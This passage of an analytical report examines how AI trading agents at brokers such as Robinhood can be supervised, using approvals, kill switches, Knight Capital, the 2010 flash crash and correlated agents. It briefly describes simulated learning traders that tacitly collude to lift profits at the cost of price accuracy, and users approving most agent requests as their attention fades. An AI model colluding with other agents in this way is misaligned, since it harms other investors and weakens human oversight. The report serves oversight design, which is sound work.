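The broker is therefore best placed to do the first review, with exchanges and regulators looking for patterns across firms. If Robinhood, for example, tells a customer that an agent's orders look like spoofing and explains why, the customer can no longer claim not to have known, and leaving the agent running would be much closer to recklessness. A broker that found the pattern and did nothing would have trouble defending its own supervision.

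## Trade approvals and kill switches

Whoever notices that an agent is misbehaving needs a way to stop it. Trade approvals prevent the agent from sending an order until the customer agrees to it. A kill switch lets someone stop the agent from sending any orders, and stricter versions also cancel the orders it has already placed. Approvals rely on a person to check every trade, while a kill switch only helps if a person or program notices the trouble in time.

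### Approving every trade

Robinhood turns approvals on by default for the agent in its app, which is probably the best protection available for customers who trade occasionally. If a customer asks for 25 shares of XYZ and the agent misreads this as 2,500, the customer can see the $25,000 order on the approval screen and refuse it.

Human approval of trades becomes a weaker check the more often it is requested, though most of the evidence comes from outside finance. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a pop-up reminder in their electronic records with each additional one they received during the same patient visit.

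Coding agents are a closer comparison, because many ask permission before editing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests, and it warned that people stop paying close attention over time. That approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve most requests from an agent that is usually right.

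Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That shift is reasonable for a programmer at a screen who can undo a bad edit, but a customer who turns off trade approvals may not be watching and can't undo a completed trade.

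Careful review is even harder when errors are rare. Suppose an agent sends 30 orders a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. The customer will approve correct orders for six or seven weeks, on average, before a wrong one appears. Spending 20 seconds on each order takes ten minutes a day, which some people might keep up. If the agent places an order every minute while US exchanges are open, the same review takes more than two hours a day.

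Some problems don't show up in any single request. A customer who wanted a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers can't tell whether an order for 25 shares of XYZ is a mistake. The agent that lost $886 in a day of round trips would have needed 780 approvals, and each order would have looked fine. An approval screen would help customers notice such a pattern if it also showed the day's total trades and their cost, which brokers have.

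Professional firms use approval more sparingly. The European Commission's rules let a firm submit an order that its automatic controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the request, and a designated person must authorize it. Reviewers therefore see a few unusual orders, whereas Citigroup's trader had to deal with 711 warnings on their own.

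A retail customer has no risk staff, but a broker could still ask for approval only on unusual orders. These might be purchases above a certain amount, purchases of a stock the agent has never bought before, or any trade after the tenth in a day. Roberts reports that users of Robinhood's in-app agents can already limit how much the agent trades at a time, so this would be a modest addition. Some wrong orders would still go through without approval. But customers would have less reason to turn approvals off, and they are likely to read a request more carefully if they see two a week instead of thirty a day.

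### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch can block new orders, cancel open orders, or sell what the agent has bought, but few do all three. At launch, Robinhood promised that customers could disconnect an agent "with the tap of a button", which blocks new orders, but it made no promise about open orders.

The agreement for employees testing Robinhood's in-app agent did not require the company to cancel orders it had already received, though customers' terms may differ.

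If disconnecting an agent leaves its orders open, its limit orders can still go through, because they wait in the market until the price reaches a set level. Suppose an agent has placed ten orders to buy XYZ, for 25 shares each, at $9.90, $9.80 and so on down to $9.00. The customer sees bad news about XYZ and disconnects the agent. If the price then slides to $8, all ten orders go through while the agent is off, and the customer has paid $2,362.50 for shares worth $2,000.

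The customer could cancel the ten orders by hand. Robinhood gives agents a tool for cancelling orders, but a disconnected agent can no longer use it. An order that trades at once is complete before anyone could cancel it.

European Union rules require a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its open orders on every trading venue, including orders from its clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order.

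Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm may combine procedures and switches instead of building a single button for all its systems, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Read literally, the rule only requires the kill function to cancel orders, so an algorithm that is still running could send more. Separate provisions require the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market. Robinhood's disconnection stops an agent from sending new orders but lacks the order cancellation that the kill function requires.

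Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the British version of a companion rule, trading venues must have their own kill switch. A venue must be able to cancel a member's open orders if the member is technically unable to delete them and asks the venue to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or the regulator has suspended trading.

| Switch | What triggers it | What it does | What it leaves behind |
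|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a Robinhood agent | The customer taps a button | Blocks new orders | Holdings, and open orders if the employee test terms are a guide |
| EU firm's kill function | The firm decides to use it | Cancels any or all open orders | Holdings, and an algorithm that the firm must shut down separately |
| EU limit on repeated executions | The algorithm reaches a preset number | Disables the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on | Holdings, and open orders unless the firm cancels them |
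| EU trading venue's kill function | A member's request, duplicate orders or a suspension | Cancels a member's open orders on that venue | Holdings, and orders on other venues |

None of these switches sells the agent's holdings, which is sensible because the person at the switch may not yet know which holdings were mistakes. Even cancelling orders can do harm. If the agent left a standing order to sell XYZ when the price falls to $9, cancelling every order stops the unwanted purchases but also removes the customer's protection. Under ESMA's "any subset" wording, a broker could cancel the orders to buy and keep the ones that limit losses.

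A backup kill switch also matters. A customer using an outside agent can cut the connection either at Robinhood or in the AI application, but Robinhood runs both ends of the connection for its in-app agent. If a fault froze the app but not the servers behind it, the agent could keep trading while its owner had no switch to stop it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, failed to stop its own software on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

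The fault was in old code in Knight's order router, SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. SMARS had once used a function named Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

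In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to begin on August 1. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

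Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not review them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

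Senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. That account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that would block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

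Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because incoming orders now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, its router had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

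Knight's trading also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight itself bore a loss nearly forty times the fine, so it already had a very strong reason to supervise its software, but it still did so badly. This counts against the argument that an agent's owner will supervise it well because the owner pays for its mistakes.

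### What Knight was missing

Warnings existed, but nobody had arranged for them to reach someone who would act. The emails were ignored, and Knight's main risk-monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts. The tool also didn't display the limits, so users had to memorize them, and it ran late when trading was heavy. Knight already had software that shut down trading automatically once losses passed a limit, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

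Knight also had plenty of people at work that morning, including senior staff who saw the positions grow, but they had no rule about when to act. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting is a hard decision without that guidance, because the router was also handling genuine orders, and whoever switched it off would have had to answer for those before anyone understood the fault. Staff with a threshold agreed in advance don't have to justify the decision on the spot.

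The improvised fix shows why firms should practice responding to incidents. Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, so its staff experimented on a live system. Earlier, in October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used test data to trade on a Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether others might send erroneous orders for a different reason.

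Europe's rules cover most of these gaps. A firm must have a policy for using its kill function, train its staff on its emergency arrangements, and test those arrangements every year. Regulators and trading venues must always be able to reach the people who monitor the algorithms. The European Commission also requires firms to test how employees with enough authority would contact each other outside trading hours.

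### While the customer sleeps

Robinhood presents its planned Loops feature partly as a way to run an overnight strategy "while you sleep". Its customers can already trade hundreds of stocks and funds around the clock from Sunday evening to Friday evening, and the company plans to add weekends early next year, subject to regulatory review. With approvals on, an agent can research at night, but its trades presumably have to wait for the customer, so anyone who wants it to trade while they sleep would have to turn approvals off.

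Suppose a customer does this with a $5,000 margin account and goes to bed at 11:30 p.m. The agent is meant to trade once or twice a night, but it misreads its instructions and trades every minute, the most often Robinhood's employee testers could schedule a task. By 7 a.m. it has made 450 trades, or 225 round trips. If each round trip costs 0.05%, the customer loses about $530. Overnight trading is often thinner, with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. At 0.2% a round trip, the loss would be about $1,800.

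The customer's phone would have received 450 notifications. Unlike Knight's emails, these are designed as alerts, but each reports an ordinary completed trade, and a customer whose phone was on silent would sleep through them. A single message that sounded an alarm after the twentieth trade would be more useful.

No one other than the customer is clearly responsible for watching the agent. Robinhood states that it does not monitor the agents that customers connect. In the employee test, participants were responsible for watching the app and their email even when they weren't using the agent, and a notice counted as received once Robinhood had sent or posted it, even if the tester never opened it. Robinhood also did not monitor the agent chat for complaints.

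When an agent trades overnight, the customer has the authority to stop it but is asleep. Robinhood could cut the agent off at any hour, but its terms don't oblige it to. The European duty of real-time monitoring applies whenever a firm is sending orders, so a firm that let its algorithms trade at 3 a.m. would need people watching then. A similar rule for retail brokers would make overnight agents more expensive to offer, but it would put the duty on a party able to perform it.

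Customers can at least test for free what disconnecting an agent does. They could have the agent place an order to buy one share of XYZ at $1, far below its price, and then disconnect the agent. If the order is still in the account's activity list, disconnecting doesn't cancel open orders. Few people will do this unprompted, so Robinhood could include the test in its setup.

### Letting software use the switch

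Customers need a kill switch that works automatically while they are asleep. The broker's server could disconnect an agent when it reaches a set limit on trades, daily losses or turnover. With a limit of ten trades a night, the server would have stopped the agent described above after ten minutes and five round trips, at a cost of about $12.50 instead of $530.

Only a person should be able to turn the agent back on. The European limit on repeated executions works this way, and in an agent account that person would be the customer. As with order limits, the agent must have no tool for undoing the stop.

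Automatic switches also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. On a night of major news, the strategy might need twelve trades, but the switch would stop the agent at ten. That could leave the customer holding a falling stock that the agent was about to sell. The broker could let a stopped agent keep selling, but sometimes the selling is the mistake, as when an agent told to sell 25 shares sells all 2,500 that the customer owns.

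The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what they cost. Suppose a false stop costs the customer $5 on average in missed trades, and stopping a real runaway saves about $520. The limit is then worth having if at least one stop in a hundred is genuine. For a large account with a complicated strategy, a false stop might cost hundreds of dollars, so the limit would have to be much more accurate.

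This arithmetic doesn't account for annoyance. People who keep waking up to a stopped agent will raise the limit or remove it, just as they turn off approvals. The European rules require firms to review their manipulation-detection systems at least once a year, including how well they avoid false alarms and missed cases. A broker could do the same for its automatic switches by testing a proposed limit against the past trading of all its agent accounts and counting how many it would have stopped. A customer is much less able to do this because they have only one account and perhaps a few weeks of trading.

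Some triggers need very little tuning. A broker could pause any agent whose owner hasn't opened the app for three days, a looser version of India's daily login. This would not have helped the customer who lost $530 overnight, but it would stop forgotten agents, and after a false alarm the owner would only have to tap the screen.

If a fall in the market pushed thousands of agents past their loss limits within a few minutes, and each kill switch sold everything in its account, the sales would drive prices down further and trigger more switches. An automatic switch that blocks new orders, cancels open purchases and leaves existing holdings alone doesn't add to the selling.

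## The flash crash of 2010 and many machines acting at once

Automatic selling has set off more automatic selling in this way before. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Many firms' programs took part, and most worked as their owners intended, so a supervisor checking any one of them might have found nothing wrong.

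### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length. The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling and swinging all day, and fewer buyers than usual were waiting in the market. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned, a common and legitimate reason to sell.

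The company used an automated program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the joint report, the company had taken price and time into account in an earlier sale of this size, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. The first buyers of the company's contracts included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs typically hold a position for only seconds or minutes. When they sold, often to one another, those sales also counted as volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800 in the next, even though no new buyers want to keep any. The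 regulators' staffs found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1%. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the program still had some 40,000 to sell. Then several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts in about half a second, and the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%. Terrence Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the company that owns the exchange, told a Senate committee that the gap between buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points.

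That set off a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Buyers had come back, so the price recovered even though the fund company's program kept selling for the first few of those minutes.

### Why so many sensible pauses did harm

The fall had already spread to shares, because some traders were buying the cheap futures and selling shares against them. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the data was right, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades at odd prices, and how much risk the firm had taken on. Some firms came back offering worse prices, and others withdrew.

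With so few buyers left, some prices became absurd. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Market makers had to quote a price at all times, and some met that duty with placeholders, such as one cent, that they never expected anyone to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary customers, some of whom had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

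Each firm that paused could defend its decision. A program that receives a price 5% lower than a few minutes earlier, with no news, can't tell a bargain from a broken data feed. Firms had reason to suspect the data that afternoon. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the public feed with growing delays during the fall, up to 90 seconds. Knight Capital's losses two years later show how a firm can lose money by trading when it should stop.

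The pauses did harm because so many firms paused at once. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 500 shares of XYZ at close to $10, and a customer sells 1,000. If one market maker pauses, the others are still offering to buy 4,500 shares and the sale goes through normally. If all ten pause, the same sale goes through at a placeholder price of one cent. No market maker knows how many of the others have paused. Each has more reason to pause as the price drops, and the others' pauses make it drop further.

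The exchange's five-second pause stopped both sellers and buyers, but a firm's own switch withdraws only that firm's orders. If the firms that use their switches are the buyers, the remaining sell orders have nothing to trade with. A broker that disconnected thousands of agents during a crash would face the same problem. Cutting them off would help if most of them were selling and hurt if most were buying, so the broker would have to know which before acting.

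### Arguments about the cause

Many people blamed high-frequency traders at the time. Kirilenko and colleagues, using records that identified the account behind each trade, concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They tended to take the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price moved, ahead of slower traders, which sped up the move. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in the published version of their paper that the fastest traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. Trading this way did little harm on calm days but added to the damage during the crash.

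Their paper supports the joint report's account of the large sale but doesn't independently confirm it. Kirilenko worked at the CFTC, and the regulators' staffs based part of their account of how the crash started on an early draft of the paper.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), whose paper is also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Traders normally keep the E-mini and funds like SPY in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so a large seller in one market reaches buyers in both. Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, which left the fund company selling only to the buyers on one exchange. Ananth Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* similarly concludes that the division of trading among many venues helps explain the most extreme price moves in shares.

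In April 2015 the US government put part of the blame for the crash on Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing the E-mini for years, including on the day of the crash. Sarao used a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price came near. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he ran the program for more than four hours and 25 minutes on May 6, and it changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders in the book, but only 81 of their contracts traded.

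Sarao settled in November 2016, agreeing to pay more than $38 million and admitting that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked her not to send him back to prison because he had helped them catch other traders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

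Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They examined every change to the order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that large orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. Sarao's orders were of that kind, and he had cancelled them by 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He admitted contributing to an imbalance, not causing the crash as headlines suggested, and a defendant who hopes for a light sentence has good reason not to argue over the wording. But Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an effect, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals their programs were using. The paper's simulations support the joint report's account of a large sale in an unsettled market.

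Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second halt ended the crash. At almost the same moment, the data feed began marking late trade reports as late, and traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. They call this explanation preliminary and acknowledge that the halt may have made the correction possible.

These disputes affect how much a supervisor could have done. If the large sale was the trigger, the fund company, or the broker whose program it used, might have prevented the crash with one control on that program, such as a minimum price or a rule to slow down when buyers became scarce. If the market was so fragile that almost any large order could have caused a crash, the same control would have helped that day but left the market just as fragile. The evidence favors the large sale as the trigger, but the sale caused a crash only because of how hundreds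 of other programs reacted to it.

### Price bands and halts

Regulators responded with controls on the whole market. In June 2010 the SEC approved a pilot program that paused trading in a single stock after a sudden large move. The pause came only after a trade at a bad price, so on May 31, 2012, the SEC approved a replacement that prevents such trades, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

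The replacement is a set of price bands known as limit up-limit down. NYSE's *LULD Plan*, the exchanges' joint rulebook, bars trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for most others. With a 5% band, Accenture at $39.98 could have traded no lower than about $37.98. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes so that people can decide whether the move is real.

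The SEC also revised the halts that stop the whole US stock market. The fall of 9% to 10% on May 6 had not triggered one, because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The revised halts were first used in March 2020, when selling at the start of the pandemic triggered the 7% halt on four days.

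### 1,278 halts in one morning

The first serious test of the price bands came on August 24, 2015, after Chinese shares fell heavily. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning because of the exchange's own safeguards. This caused trouble for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Professional traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and selling the shares inside it. They can't do that safely when some of those shares aren't trading.

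Prices of many funds fell much further than the shares they held. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that the bands triggered 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other securities. The affected funds therefore stopped more than three times each on average, although 80% of all such products did not stop at all. (Counts vary. An executive at the exchange operator Bats put the number of halts at 1,529.)

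Late openings don't explain everything, since a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study by Gerig and Murphy published by the SEC, attributes the pauses to a burst of trading combined with a retreat by the firms that usually offer to buy and sell. This closely resembles what happened in May 2010. The price bands kept fund prices from falling to a cent, but they didn't require anyone to buy.

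The halts may have added to the problem. A trader who wants to buy an underpriced fund and sell the shares it holds needs both to be trading, which may rarely happen when each security halts and reopens on its own schedule. One trader told InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* that five minutes was sometimes too short for prices to settle, so some funds halted again almost as soon as they reopened. The market-wide halt, which stops all trading at once, was not triggered because the S&P 500 fell only about 5%. A year later the exchanges were planning fewer pauses and a standard way of reopening, according to Markets Media (2016).

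### Agents that share a model

The programs of 2010 had different owners, code and aims, and prices were the main link between them. AI agents can have more in common, as in the XYZ sell-off, where thousands of them ran on one model. Owners may also connect their agents to the same news service and copy instructions from the same sample page. Agents with unrelated owners may then place similar orders before any price has moved.

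This similarity differs from herding, which usually means copying other traders. If 7,000 agents read the same company announcement and each concludes that the shares are worth buying, none of them has copied anyone. The distinction matters because the evidence on the two differs.

The evidence on copying is mildly reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader in these studies receives a private hint about an asset's value and can also see how earlier traders have traded. They found that the models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people do, but that instructions to maximize profit could still lead the models to herd.

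We can learn little from that result about agents that receive the same hint, because the experiment gives each trader separate information, whereas customers' agents often read the same headlines. Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market whose traders were language models with different assigned strategies. The models kept to their strategies, such as buying underpriced shares or following trends, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira points out that prompts could therefore produce correlated trading. If so, the variety of customers' instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. Ten thousand agents on one model could behave differently if their owners asked for different things, but many beginners will start from whatever example the broker suggests.

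Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found a more troubling kind of similarity in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively against one another, without any agreement or communication. This raised their profits and made prices less accurate. In some conditions it happened because all the traders had learned the same mistaken lesson. They were simple learning programs, not language models, so the result shows that shared errors can move a market in theory, but it doesn't measure how often Claude or ChatGPT makes such errors.

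Official bodies have mostly issued warnings. A November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and react the same way under stress. Both warnings are plausible, but neither body had observed AI agents causing such an episode. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data.

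Academic work on trading agents also contains few measurements. Aldridge and colleagues argue, without measurements, that links between autonomous systems raise the potential for correlated behavior. Gong's market model is largely untested.

The size of the market also counts against the more dramatic warnings, at least for now. Robinhood's agents traded $1.6 billion between May and mid-November, a tiny fraction of one day's trading in US shares. Agents could hardly move the S&P 500 with that amount, but they could move a small company's share price, and an instruction to find little-known AI suppliers would direct them to small companies.

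### Seven thousand small orders

Suppose XYZ is a small maker of cooling equipment, and about $20 million of its shares change hands on a normal day. One morning it announces a contract with a data center operator. Some 7,000 customers have agents looking for companies like this, and every agent decides to put its customer's entire $5,000 account into XYZ. Seven thousand accounts is 3.5% of the roughly 200,000 agent accounts at Robinhood, although in practice they would be spread over several brokers.

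The 7,000 orders of $5,000 add up to $35 million, or 175% of a normal day's trading. Each order is affordable, within the agent's spending cap and far below any sensible size limit. A $50,000 limit on daily turnover doesn't stop the orders, since each agent has bought only once. Customers who have kept trade approvals on see a request to buy $5,000 of a company with good news, and many would approve it. Nobody has spoofed orders or traded with themselves.

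If all the orders arrive within five minutes, demand is around 137 times the roughly $256,000 of the stock that normally trades in that time. The price reaches the top of its band and the exchange pauses trading. The pause helps to the extent that owners of XYZ notice the jump and decide to sell. But the 7,000 instructions haven't changed, and some agents may treat the pause as further evidence that something important is happening.

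Suppose the agents pay 20% more than XYZ is worth, and the price falls back the next day. Their $35 million of shares is then worth about $29.2 million. Each customer has lost around $833, which looks like an ordinary bad day for a speculative stock. Together they have lost $5.8 million, mostly to people who already owned XYZ or sold it quickly. Some people who never used an agent also lost money because they bought XYZ that morning at a price the agents had set.

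It takes far fewer agents to affect the market. The program that sold the E-mini contracts in 2010 was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume. In XYZ, 9% of a day's trading is $1.8 million, which 360 agents with $5,000 each could buy.

Selling could be worse, because agents may have a reason to sell together even without news. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common way of training trading programs that divides a program's profit by how much prices are swinging, so the program learns to hold less when markets become volatile. A customer can get a similar effect from a language model by asking it to cut risk when prices get rough. Suppose the 7,000 agents each hold $5,000 of XYZ and halve their positions when its volatility doubles. Each agent is being careful, but together they sell $17.5 million, or 87.5% of a day's trading. This makes the price swing more and gives them a reason to sell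 again.

### What the supervisor of one account cannot see

In the XYZ example, a customer can read the agent's log and find a sensible argument for buying shares in a company with a new contract, but the log doesn't show that 6,999 other agents produced similar arguments in the same few minutes. A size limit fitted to the stock, like the one Merrill Lynch eventually adopted, wouldn't help either, because $5,000 is a trivial amount of XYZ.

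A broker could see part of the rush at once by adding up agents' orders by stock. If 1,000 of the 7,000 customers are at one firm, their orders come to $5 million, a quarter of a normal day's trading. The checks that the Market Access Rule requires would miss this, since they measure each customer's orders against that customer's own limits. Even a broker that added up the orders would have to guess at the other customers' $30 million. The market maker that fills many of the orders would notice the rush sooner than anyone, but it has no duty to warn the customers, and its natural response is to raise its price.

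Exchanges can see a surge in XYZ on their own venues, and price bands respond to it, but exchanges can't tell from this whether the cause is a real change in the company's prospects, a faulty data feed that thousands of agents share, or an overnight update to one model. The right response depends on the cause. If the company's prospects have changed, halting XYZ delays a price change that should happen. If a feed is faulty, the agents will keep buying until somebody fixes it, and disconnecting them one account at a time will take too long.

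An account's supervisor also can't know who will still be trading a minute from now. Stop-loss orders almost always work as a precaution, but the people who had placed them on Accenture shares in 2010 could not have known that automated buyers had stopped trading. An agent that sells XYZ at a 10% loss also depends on buyers it knows nothing about, and some of them may be agents running on the same model and about to reach the same limit.

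## Customer, broker, developer or regulator: who is best placed to supervise

Someone watching a single account can't see 7,000 agents buying XYZ at once. Most of the other failures would be visible from one account, including the order for 2,500 shares instead of 25 and the night of pointless trades. The table compares the parties who could watch for these failures. The broker has two columns because it knows much more about an agent in its own app than about one a customer connects from outside. Exchanges share a column with regulators because exchanges police trading under the regulators' oversight.

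| | Customer | Broker, outside agent | Broker, in-app agent | AI developer | Regulators and exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the orders | Their own, if they look | All the agent's orders at that broker | All the agent's orders at that broker | Those its model writes, but not always whether they trade | Orders from many brokers, mostly afterwards |
| Sees the instructions and reasoning | Yes | No, only the agent's tool calls | Probably, if it logs prompts as it does for employee testers | Yes, if it runs the model on its own servers | Only by asking |
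| Can stop the agent | Yes, when awake | Yes, at any hour | Yes, at any hour | Yes, by cutting off a user or withdrawing a model | Can halt a stock or the whole market, but not easily one agent |
| Can pay for harm | Up to their savings | Usually | Usually | Large companies can, small ones may not | No |
| Already has a duty | To keep the contract and not manipulate markets | To check orders and supervise its business | The same, and perhaps an adviser's duties | None specific to trading, unless it counts as an adviser | To oversee markets and firms, but not each account |

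None of the four has a good answer in every row of the table. The broker comes closest for an in-app agent. For an outside agent, the customer and the developer have its instructions, while the broker has the clearest legal duty and can act at any hour.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which keeps the total cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible. The same principle is a sensible guide to who should supervise AI trading agents.

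Who is best placed to supervise an agent depends partly on how much it trades. By a rough estimate, checking 30 orders a day takes a customer about ten minutes, which costs about $840 a year if the customer's time is worth $20 an hour. If the agent trades only twice a week, checking takes about 35 minutes a year, worth $12.

Now suppose the broker does the work, and its staff spend 15 minutes reviewing each of 2,000 flagged accounts a day, out of 200,000. That takes about 63 full-time reviewers. At $100,000 a year each, they cost the broker $6.3 million, or roughly $31 for each of the 200,000 accounts. These figures are invented, and a bad detector or complicated cases could double the cost. Even so, customers can probably supervise agents that seldom trade at little cost, while the broker can supervise busy ones for much less than customers can.

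Which party can prevent or limit a loss at the lowest cost also depends on what goes wrong. The customer can limit the loss at no cost by depositing less. If an agent tends to misread quantities, the developer can correct this once for every customer at every broker. The broker can catch an order that is far too large for the account at the lowest cost, because its server already processes the order.

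In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to ask which party is best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of preventing it, and to act on the answer. This version counts against the customer because few customers know how often their agent makes mistakes. A developer can measure the error rate over thousands of trials, and a broker can compare many agents' orders.

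The threat of liability may not be enough to make people careful. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav argued that algorithmic trading weakens each of the usual grounds for liability. Intent is hard to prove when a program reacts in ways its designers did not foresee. Carelessness is hard to define when even well-run firms make small errors, and liability without fault could drive traders away, because a small error can cause enormous losses. Yadav was writing about professional firms, but the argument is stronger for AI agents, because their owners usually did not write them. This supports imposing duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

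### The case for the customer

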